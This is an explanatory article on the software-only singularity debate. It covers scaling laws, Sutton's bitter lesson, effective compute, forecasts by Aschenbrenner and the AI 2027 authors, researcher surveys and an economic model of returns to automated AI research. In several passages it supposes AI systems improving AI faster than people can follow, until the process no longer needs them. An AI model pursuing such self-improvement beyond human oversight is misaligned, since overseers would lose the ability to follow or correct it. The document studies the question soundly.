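# The software-only singularity debate and the scaling view of AI progress

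## What the dispute is about

A software-only singularity is a hypothetical runaway acceleration of AI progress that comes entirely from better algorithms, data and code, while the stock of computer chips stays roughly the same. Some writers call it a software intelligence explosion. Suppose a leading AI developer could not buy, rent or build any more chips, and AI systems took over all of its research, from proposing ideas to running experiments and interpreting results. The question is whether its progress would speed up, hold steady or fade.

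Informed people give different answers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) holds that the evidence so far, though preliminary and mixed, is consistent with progress speeding up. Its co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. An essayist writing in a newsletter for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, leans the other way and expects a shortage of computing power to hold the process back. The disagreement is odd because many people who expect the acceleration also credit most past progress to growing computing power, so on the face of it they should expect a developer with a fixed stock of chips to stall.

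No developer is planning such a freeze, which is a thought experiment to isolate what software can do alone. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has signed deals worth about $800 billion, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But the thought experiment does bear on real plans. After going through the same filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, is the company's core business plan.

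### Compute and its three uses

AI researchers call computing power "compute" and usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Developers use compute in three ways. They run experiments to test ideas, mostly at a smaller scale than the final training run, which is the long computation that produces a model for release. They also use compute for inference, which means running finished models for customers or their own staff.

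The final training run accounts for a small share of what AI developers spend on compute for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of released models made up 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they found shares of 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a somewhat lower share of actual operations. Still, the size of the final run is a poor guide to a developer's total effort. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor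 GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it, including experiments.

If its supply of chips were frozen, a developer could still move chips between uses, but the gain would be limited. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two thirds of it went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic could have raised that amount by about half by cutting off every customer, but only once. Automated researchers would also add to the demand for chips, because they are models that need inference, and a chip that runs one is not available for an experiment.

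### What a scaling law predicts

The belief that compute drives progress has a quantitative basis. Researchers judge a language model in training by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this error falls along a predictable curve, a power law, as model size, training data or well-allocated compute grows, provided that the other factors do not hold the model back. They fitted a plain power law. Later teams added a constant to improve the fit, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts, which gives the form

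L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

Here C is compute, C₀ is a constant fitted to the data, and L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. The second term is the reducible error, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

If the scaling exponent is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of about 11 per cent. Halving the error would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times. Scaling gives reliable returns, but each further step takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the exponent as small in many language-model experiments and notes that the slope differs between experimental regimes, so a scaling law is a local empirical model, not a theorem. The loss also does not translate directly into what a model can do for its users.

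### The bitter lesson

Ten months before that paper, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), made a broader claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

Sutton's first example is chess. The program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode what people understand about the game. Sutton says these researchers were not good losers and complained that people did not play by brute force. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Researchers' enormous efforts to avoid search proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale and let programs learn by playing against themselves. In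 speech recognition, the entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, included systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did far more computation, and deep learning later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, early researchers looked for edges, generalised cylinders or hand-designed image features. Modern neural networks build in little more than convolution (applying the same filter across the whole image) and a few assumptions about what can change in a picture without changing its content.

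Sutton sees the same pattern in all four. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then plateaus, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning. He says the ultimate cause is the exponentially falling cost of computation. He concedes that if the available computation stayed constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance, but he faults researchers for acting as if it were constant when it was not. His concession matters to this dispute because a freeze on chips would make their assumption true. His examples all come from decades in which computation kept getting cheaper, so they don't directly show what would happen if a developer's supply stopped growing.

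The essay is also more compatible with software progress than its reputation suggests. Search, self-play and hidden Markov models are all algorithms, and people had to invent them before cheap computation was of any use. An economist revisiting the essay for Econlib in 2026 thought Sutton was right about the direction but added that efficient scaling still depends on human insight into how to structure these systems. Sutton would probably not object, since he opposes building researchers' knowledge of chess or speech into a program but accepts better general methods of learning. He wants systems that can make discoveries for themselves.

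### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress is any improvement in AI that does not come from more compute. Examples include the replacement of LSTMs, an older type of neural network, by the Transformer, the design behind today's language models; reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer; and the careful filtering of training data. Researchers measure these gains by the compute they save. If an old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10^24, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain.

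A developer can therefore increase the effective size of a training run without adding chips. If its hardware allows a run of 10^25 FLOP, a tenfold gain in efficiency gives the run an effective size of 10^26 FLOP, and the resulting model is as good as one trained by the old method with ten times the compute. In the formula above, the effective figure replaces C, so the reducible error falls by the same 11 per cent. Three such gains would make the run effectively a thousand times larger and cut the error by about 29 per cent. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and the company's much later gpt-oss-20b. Both took the same amount of training compute, but the later model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

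The equivalence is an idealisation. It assumes that a new method gives the same gain at every scale, whereas some innovations help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. It also breaks down for distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance, but it does not thereby make the small model surpass the larger one. Efficiency can also mean two things once AI systems do the research. More efficient inference lets the same chips run more automated researchers, while more efficient training yields better ones. Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how a measure of software quality should weigh the two.

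### From Good's machine to the software-only version

The idea that machines might take over improving themselves is much older than this vocabulary. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

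The last step needs an extra premise, that machines get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. If the difficulty grows faster, each machine can still design a better successor, but progress slows down. Economists now express this balance as a single number, the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

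Good's argument was about machines in general and did not distinguish hardware from software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for the process. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that people now associate the term with AI systems' growing ability to write code without supervision. He is sceptical that this ability implies recursive self-improvement, because computers can check code automatically, and skill at coding need not extend to everything else that self-improvement would require.

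The current debate divides Good's intelligence explosion by what improves. In the software-driven version, AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods, which produce better AI systems on much the same hardware. In a hardware-driven version, AI systems could help design better chips, or AI and robotics could automate chip production to make more of them. Chan and colleagues give two reasons for watching software first. The first is that AI systems are improving quickly at the kind of work AI research involves. The second is that a developer can use an improved model to help build the next one almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

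The software-only version makes the strongest claim of these, because it predicts an explosion even if the supply of chips, one of the main inputs to research, stays fixed. Someone can reject it and still expect an explosion once AI systems also improve chips and make more of them. Rapid progress during a boom in chip-building does not prove that software alone would have been enough.

### Fast progress and accelerating progress

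Fast growth counts as an explosion only if it accelerates. Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency doubles every six months. After five years it has doubled ten times and is about a thousand times higher, but its growth rate has not changed. If each doubling instead takes three quarters as long as the one before (six months, then four and a half, then a little over three), the same ten doublings take just under two years. If each doubling takes a third longer than the last, they take about 25 years.

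The word "singularity" also comes from the accelerating case, where the arithmetic, taken literally, packs an infinite number of doublings into 24 months. Nobody expects that to happen. Chan and colleagues point out that such models break down at the extreme, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They use "explosion" to mean only an acceleration that squeezes years of progress into months or less before reaching these limits, in contrast to the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years.

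In a software-only singularity, each round of improvement has to shorten the next one without new chips or additional human researchers. If AI assistants doubled the pace of a company's research and the pace then stayed at that level, the company would gain a great deal, but this would not qualify because later rounds would not keep getting shorter. An outside observer might struggle to tell the two apart in the first few months, and Chan and colleagues concede that they have no precise test for when an explosion has begun.

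## Why scaling optimists and singularity-minded thinkers are often the same people

Two groups of writers predicted self-accelerating AI long before anyone trained a large language model. One extrapolated from the falling price of computing hardware, while the other expected someone to discover the right algorithms, after which hardware would matter much less. Many people who now expect a software-only singularity draw on both views.

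### Forecasts from hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought machines would match human abilities once affordable computers matched the processing power of the brain. In 1998 he expected that to happen in the 2020s, on a machine costing about $1,000, a decade after computers reached the level of lizards and mice. He also blamed weak hardware for AI's disappointing record, writing that researchers had "marked time" for 30 of the field's first 50 years because of it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, generalised from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to a "law of accelerating returns" for technology as a whole. In his 2024 book he still dated human-level AI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045.

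Both men expected runaway growth, but through a different mechanism from the one now in dispute. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the mathematics to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 wrote equations in which AI workers speed up Moore's law. Moravec did the same in 1999 and 2003. In these models, better chips run more AI workers, who design better chips, so freezing the hardware would stop the loop. Recent modellers instead treat compute as constant, on the assumption that it grows much more slowly than software efficiency. A believer in the software-only version can therefore cite Moravec on when capable machines would arrive, but not for the claim that growth would then run away without better hardware.

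### Forecasts from insight

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a small team with a few deep insights could build an AI that improved its own algorithms and went from insignificance to overwhelming ability, possibly within weeks. Hanson replied that progress had nearly always come from many small contributions spread across an economy, so no single project was likely to pull so far ahead. Much of the dispute was about whether intelligence depends on a few general principles or on a large body of accumulated know-how.

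New chips were not essential to Yudkowsky's account, and he has persistently criticised Moravec's way of forecasting. In a 2021 essay he argued that the brain's processing power is little help in predicting when AI will arrive, because the compute a machine needs depends on which algorithms people have found by then. His definition of an intelligence explosion also leaves out hardware. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises it as saying that an explosion happens when investing cognitive work in better cognition raises the returns on further investment. Economists measure much the same idea with r, the returns to research effort.

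### Where the two lines met

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) in response to GPT-3. He admits that when he became interested in AI in 2004, the advocates of scaling struck him as numerologists. GPT-3 finally convinced him they were right, because OpenAI had scaled a 2018 design to more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and the expected diminishing returns did not appear.

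Gwern distinguishes a strong and a weak scaling hypothesis. The strong one, which he attributes to OpenAI, holds that researchers need only find an architecture that scales and then train ever larger versions of it. Sophisticated behaviour would then emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well at its task. The weak one, which he attributes to DeepMind, holds that general intelligence will still require a lot of compute, but mainly to find the right algorithms, which researchers must invent piece by piece. This matters for a freeze because the strong hypothesis implies that there may be few important algorithms left to find, while the weak one implies that there are many but that researchers need compute to find them.

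He also credited Moravec with having foreseen the timing, but he thought the limiting factor in 2020 was "less hardware than human". GPT-3 used an old method with known flaws, so better methods could make models much more powerful at a given size. The hardware to train larger models already existed, but organisations lacked the conviction to use what they had. He ended his summary by asking whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity?" He could not answer that from his evidence about GPT-3, which concerned what happens when developers add compute.

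Gwern later added links from the essay to two works that do give an answer. The earlier is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been raising effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Extending those trends, he projected an AI that could do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. He then predicted that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He recognised that limited compute for experiments might slow them down, but argued that they would use it far more efficiently than people do. The 2027 projection extrapolates existing trends, but the predicted acceleration does not, because no developer has ever had a workforce like that on a limited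 stock of chips.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, turns the same sequence into a month-by-month story. AI systems begin 2027 doing research tasks under human direction, then run open-ended research programmes by themselves, and eventually improve AI faster than people can follow. By publication, though, Kokotajlo's median estimate for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members of the team had medians later in the decade or in the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

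### Shared premises and shared workplaces

Scaling optimists and singularity-minded thinkers both assume that a general method can raise intelligence without separate insight into every domain. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams when a user gave it a few examples. If that pattern holds, AI research is one more domain a general learner can pick up, and a better learner will be better at it too. If competence instead comes domain by domain, as Hanson thought, a gain in one domain improves the others much more slowly.

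They also trust trend lines more than their critics do. Gwern joked that OpenAI trusted "the God of Straight Lines On Graphs", and Aschenbrenner later wrote that his forecast required only belief in straight lines on a graph. These trend lines have a good record, but they mostly predict loss. Gwern calculated that a thousandfold increase in compute over GPT-3 would reduce its loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but he said he did not know what new abilities this would bring.

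Both views hold that AI can surpass human ability. Gwern compares the human brain to a scaled-up primate brain and a powerful neural network to a scaled-up weak one, which gives no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Good's argument depends on the same premise, since his machine has to keep improving after it surpasses its designers. But a person could accept everything in these three paragraphs and still expect progress to stall for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. The premises concern how capable AI systems can become and don't settle how much computing power is needed for the research that improves them, which is the subject of the dispute.

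The overlap may also have a social explanation, in which early believers in both scaling and an intelligence explosion joined AI companies and spread the two ideas together. Gwern's list of the few people who foresaw the success of large neural networks includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI; and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. People who worked at AI companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. One PhD student said that an academic who raises the subject of an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot, while a researcher at one company said that its leaders bring it up themselves. Another participant attributed the difference to experience, because people inside the companies had watched one objection after another fail. More sceptical interviewees pointed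 out that companies beholden to investors have a reason to exaggerate. All of this is testimony from a small group, and the explanation is still conjecture because nobody has tracked what researchers believed before and after they were hired.

The overlap extends beyond forecasters and company staff. Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Sutton, is a co-author of the intelligence-explosion paper by Chan and colleagues. So are Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who have built models of a software intelligence explosion. Barto evidently does not find the idea absurd, though co-authoring the paper does not mean he expects an explosion.

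### The tension and four ways to resolve it

The bitter lesson, as most people use the term, is the claim that growth in computation contributes more to AI progress in the long run than researchers' ideas do. A software-only singularity requires ideas to drive accelerating progress with no growth in computation. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because the bitter lesson describes a past in which chips got cheaper and humans did the research, while a software-only singularity belongs to a hypothetical future in which neither is true. But evidence for the bitter lesson makes a software-only singularity harder to defend. If ideas contributed less than computation when researchers had more compute every year, proponents need to explain why ideas would achieve more once compute stopped growing.

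People who hold both views can reconcile them in four main ways. Each resolves part of the conflict, but none settles whether finding better methods itself takes a growing amount of compute.

**Efficiency multiplies compute.** Someone who believes in scaling laws should welcome any gain in effective compute, whether it comes from chips or from algorithms. Aschenbrenner's method of counting treats the two as interchangeable. Ord shows how modellers apply it to the research workforce:

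L = C × A

Here L is the amount of AI labour, C is the compute that a developer devotes to research and A is the efficiency of its software. If C stays fixed, L can still grow as quickly as A does, and more labour produces further improvements in A, so the feedback loop needs no new chips. But in the simplest version of the model, the pace of discovery depends only on the amount of labour and how hard the remaining ideas are to find. The model counts the compute used to run the researchers but has no separate term for the compute needed to test their ideas. Suppose a tenfold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run ten times as many automated researchers, but each new idea needs a test run of a fixed number of FLOP. The researchers will have ten times as many ideas, but the chips will still only be able to test as many as before. Ord also cautions that, because A measures efficiency, the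 equation describes an explosion in the quantity of labour, not in intelligence. He thinks it may still give a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

On one reading, "The Bitter Lesson" is about which methods win and leaves open where they come from. An automated researcher that invented a better general learning algorithm would then be doing what Sutton recommends. That reading is fair to the essay, but it gives less support to the idea that progress could continue with computing power frozen, because Sutton's general methods win by using a growing supply of computation. It also doesn't explain how people come up with winning methods. Looking back over the 2010s, Gwern wrote, "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come". If the algorithms came because researchers finally had enough compute to try things, inventing general methods depends on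 scale as much as using them does.

**Automated research is a search that exploits computation.** One professor in the interviews by Field and colleagues expected automated AI research to be essentially a "humongous search" over the decisions that affect a model, from its training settings to how it runs once trained. He saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work this way. On this view, the bitter lesson also applies to AI researchers, and search will surpass their taste and intuition as it surpassed those of chess grandmasters. The idea is attractive because it makes Sutton's claim a prediction of automated research rather than an objection to it. The search would still need compute, and the professor made his forecast conditional on having "the proper amount" of it. A chess program can evaluate a position in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas judging a new way to train a model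 may require training one. Two other interviewees thought that telling good ideas from bad would be harder than generating them. A developer with fixed compute could keep speeding up this search only if its AI systems got steadily better at choosing which ideas to test, or at predicting the results of large tests from small ones.

**The two beliefs don't conflict if they apply to different periods.** Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* argue roughly that compute drives progress until AI systems can do the research, and that the enormous supply of research labour drives it from then on. This is probably the most common reconciliation and the hardest to refute from past data, because the second period has not begun. But it requires that something that limited progress before the handover stops limiting it afterwards. Automation removes the limit if human labour was the scarce input, but if experiments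 were scarce, it only adds many more researchers waiting for chips. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that nobody knows how progress behaves when there is far more talent than compute. He thinks it could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute" or "go vertical".

### Who holds which view

Belief in scaling does not settle whether there will be an intelligence explosion, so people hold every combination of views on the two. In the table, those who accept scaling expect more compute and the current family of methods to keep producing large gains, while those who doubt it expect human-level AI to need a different approach. The columns cover an intelligence explosion in general because not everyone has stated a view on the software-only version.

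| | Expects an explosion | Doubts an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts scaling** | Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024); most of the *AI 2027* team (2025, since revised) | Nathan Lambert (2025); the Epoch AI essayist, who leans this way |
| **Doubts scaling** | Steven Byrnes (2025); Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021, less firmly since) | François Chollet (2017, partly revised) |

The *AI 2027* team has changed its dates more than its position. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the revised forecast from the team's AI Futures Project, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, in large part because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. By November 2026 the dates had moved earlier again. The bibliography of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists an update from the same group titled "Looks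 Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Lambert, who trains and writes about language models, expects scaling to keep improving models but thinks research involves too much friction for a runaway process. Like the Epoch AI essayist, he shows that taking compute very seriously can be a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, believes that language models will not reach superintelligence and that an undiscovered, more brain-like learning algorithm will. In 2025 he estimated that once such an algorithm does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less, and not much compute. The explosion he expects is driven by software, but it hardly needs the long series of self-improvements that Aschenbrenner describes, because most of the progress comes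 from one discovery. Yudkowsky long expected something similar. The success of language models has made him less definite, and he now considers it open whether they will reach superintelligence or whether the field needs another invention as important as the Transformer, though he has not softened his view of what follows if they do reach it.

Chollet designed the ARC tests, which measure how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles. Field and colleagues cite him as a leading critic of the intelligence explosion. He argues that diminishing returns and other constraints would hold back any self-improving system. The essay they cite predates GPT-2, and his view of current methods has changed since. In December 2024 he described the score of o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, as a step-function increase in what AI could do, though he maintained that enlarging earlier models alone would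 not have achieved it. His doubts about scaling have therefore weakened, but his argument against an explosion does not depend on them.

Some people don't fit this pattern. Kurzweil holds both views, but the acceleration he predicts has always depended on better hardware, so he isn't an example of someone who expects a software-only singularity. Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use more computation win in the long run, but he argued in a 2025 interview that language models are the wrong route because they imitate people instead of learning from experience. Someone can therefore accept the bitter lesson without believing in scaling language models, though most people in this debate accept both.

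### What researchers say when asked

Named writers are a poor guide to opinion in the field, since people with strong views are the ones who publish them. The most detailed study of other researchers' views is by Field and colleagues, who invited 182 people in 2025 and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needs people. They then asked whether participants expected this or were sceptical of parts of it.

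Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But in 16 of the interviews, participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, and in 11 they cited compute as a possible limit. Some of them considered compute an engineering problem that could be solved by building more, but that solution doesn't work if the supply of chips is fixed. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

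The sample was not random. Ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, some of them from an AI safety training programme. Others had published on self-improvement or joined workshops on related subjects. One researcher, Field, devised the categories alone, and an AI model sorted participants into the groups shown in the charts. The study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many people accept them.

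AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has far larger samples but asks a broader question. Its survey respondents rate how likely this argument is to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and within five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 54 per cent of respondents gave the argument a probability above 40 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in 2016.

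In the next round, in October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Only 299 answered the question about the explosion argument. Their median answer was in the 41 to 60 per cent band, as it had been among 232 respondents in 2016 and 386 in 2022. Opinion had barely changed since 2016, despite the release of GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

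Other answers in the same survey suggest that the typical respondent thought a fast explosion unlikely. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years. Perhaps many respondents accept the argument in principle but expect the process to take decades. Others may have been thinking of faster technological progress in general, which the question also covers.

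A fourth round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, closed the gap on dates but not on the main issue. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median year given by the 1,580 respondents for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2042, five years earlier than in the previous round. The survey team thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws names from. If the division Field and colleagues found is real, these surveys may understate belief in an intelligence explosion among the people closest to the work.

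In an online poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about both current AI methods and self-improvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the results. About 52 per cent thought that AI with the general abilities of a well-trained person would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19 per cent considered current methods sufficient and 26 per cent thought they might be. On self-improvement, 26 per cent believed that AI could already improve itself recursively, and another 21 per cent expected this within two years. The poll counted a system as self-improving if it helps to build a better successor with little human involvement, which is a much lower bar than a self-sustaining acceleration. The totals also don't show how the two beliefs overlap, since everyone who expects self-improvement soon could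 also think a breakthrough necessary, or none of them could. The claim that scaling optimists and believers in an explosion are often the same people therefore rests on prominent examples, and nobody has measured how common the combination is.

None of these surveys asked respondents to assume a fixed supply of chips. The *AI 2027* team came closer when it asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI assistants but no additional compute. Most expected a modest speedup. The team's scenario goes from such gains to superintelligence in about a year by assuming that they compound.

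## The case that software alone could keep accelerating AI progress

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that small gains from ordinary software improvements could compound, without a sudden leap in ability, if AI systems make the improvements and then benefit from them. They make this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. Eth and Davidson imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research, and they hold the stock of chips constant from the day such systems arrive. They conclude that accelerating progress is "at least decently likely", though they don't think anyone can be confident either way.

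### The feedback loop

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a model that can do AI research can use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years.

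Chan and colleagues get a similar figure using a different method. They estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands.

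Both estimates assume that an automated researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models, which may be too optimistic. The first system able to replace a human expert might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of the expert's thought. Forethought calculates that even 10 million copies would then do only the work of a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the cost to fall quickly as software improves, so a high initial cost would delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

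When AI systems do AI research, better software adds research effort without new chips by making each system need less compute, work faster or become more capable. The added effort then goes into improving the software further.

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but Chan and colleagues think automated AI research would be different because AI would do much more of the work. When people do most of the research, a better tool speeds up only part of it, but under full automation each software advance speeds up nearly all of it. They calculate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply an automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

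A growing workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate the problem with a deliberately crude example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three times as many papers, the two researchers need three months to write all six. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers need four and a half months to write, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

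Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers write the next three papers in six weeks, and four researchers finish the following doubling in about five weeks. If this pattern continued forever, the whole series would fit into eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

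### The condition for acceleration

Economists have an equation for this balance. Ord traces it to a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which diminishing returns make explosive growth harder to achieve. Applied to AI, it says:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only about 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of the software level halves the rate at which the same researchers improve it.

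While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ has to rise in proportion to A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of E. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. Researchers can therefore try to estimate r from past growth in A and E, before any AI system has automated the work.

Full automation changes what determines E. On fixed chips, the amount of research effort rises in proportion to the level of software, so A can take the place of E in the equation:

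growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. When λ is 1, that factor is 2^(1/r − 1).

The table applies the formula with λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes 30 days.

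| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in days | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | about 296 days |
| 1 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | about 100 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | about 73 days |

At r = 1.5, the doubling times add up to 1/(1 − 0.79), or just under five times the first, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 145 days. At r = 0.7, the total time grows without limit as doublings continue.

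Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Forethought roughly estimates that a 32-fold gain in ten months would be comparable to what the leading developers now achieve in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The gain would also come when AI systems were already good enough to do the research. An r of exactly 1 would be a remarkable coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might hold progress near that value by adding restrictions when AI moves too fast and lifting them when it seems slow, much as governments did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

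The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ determines how sharply. If λ were 0.3 and r were still 1.5, each doubling would take 93 per cent as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings would take about 15 times as long as the first one. Chan and colleagues use averages of historical estimates in which λ is well above 1. On those figures, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months if nothing else slowed it.

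Replacing E with A is the least secure step in the derivation. The replacement holds by definition for gains in running costs, since halving the cost doubles the number of copies. For gains in training, it requires a guess about how many ordinary researchers each more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to training efficiency, and call the assumption potentially questionable.

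### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that a software-only singularity is feasible. He counted it as feasible only if software could raise effective compute to more than 500 times its existing trend, a fairly high bar that he equated with about five years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

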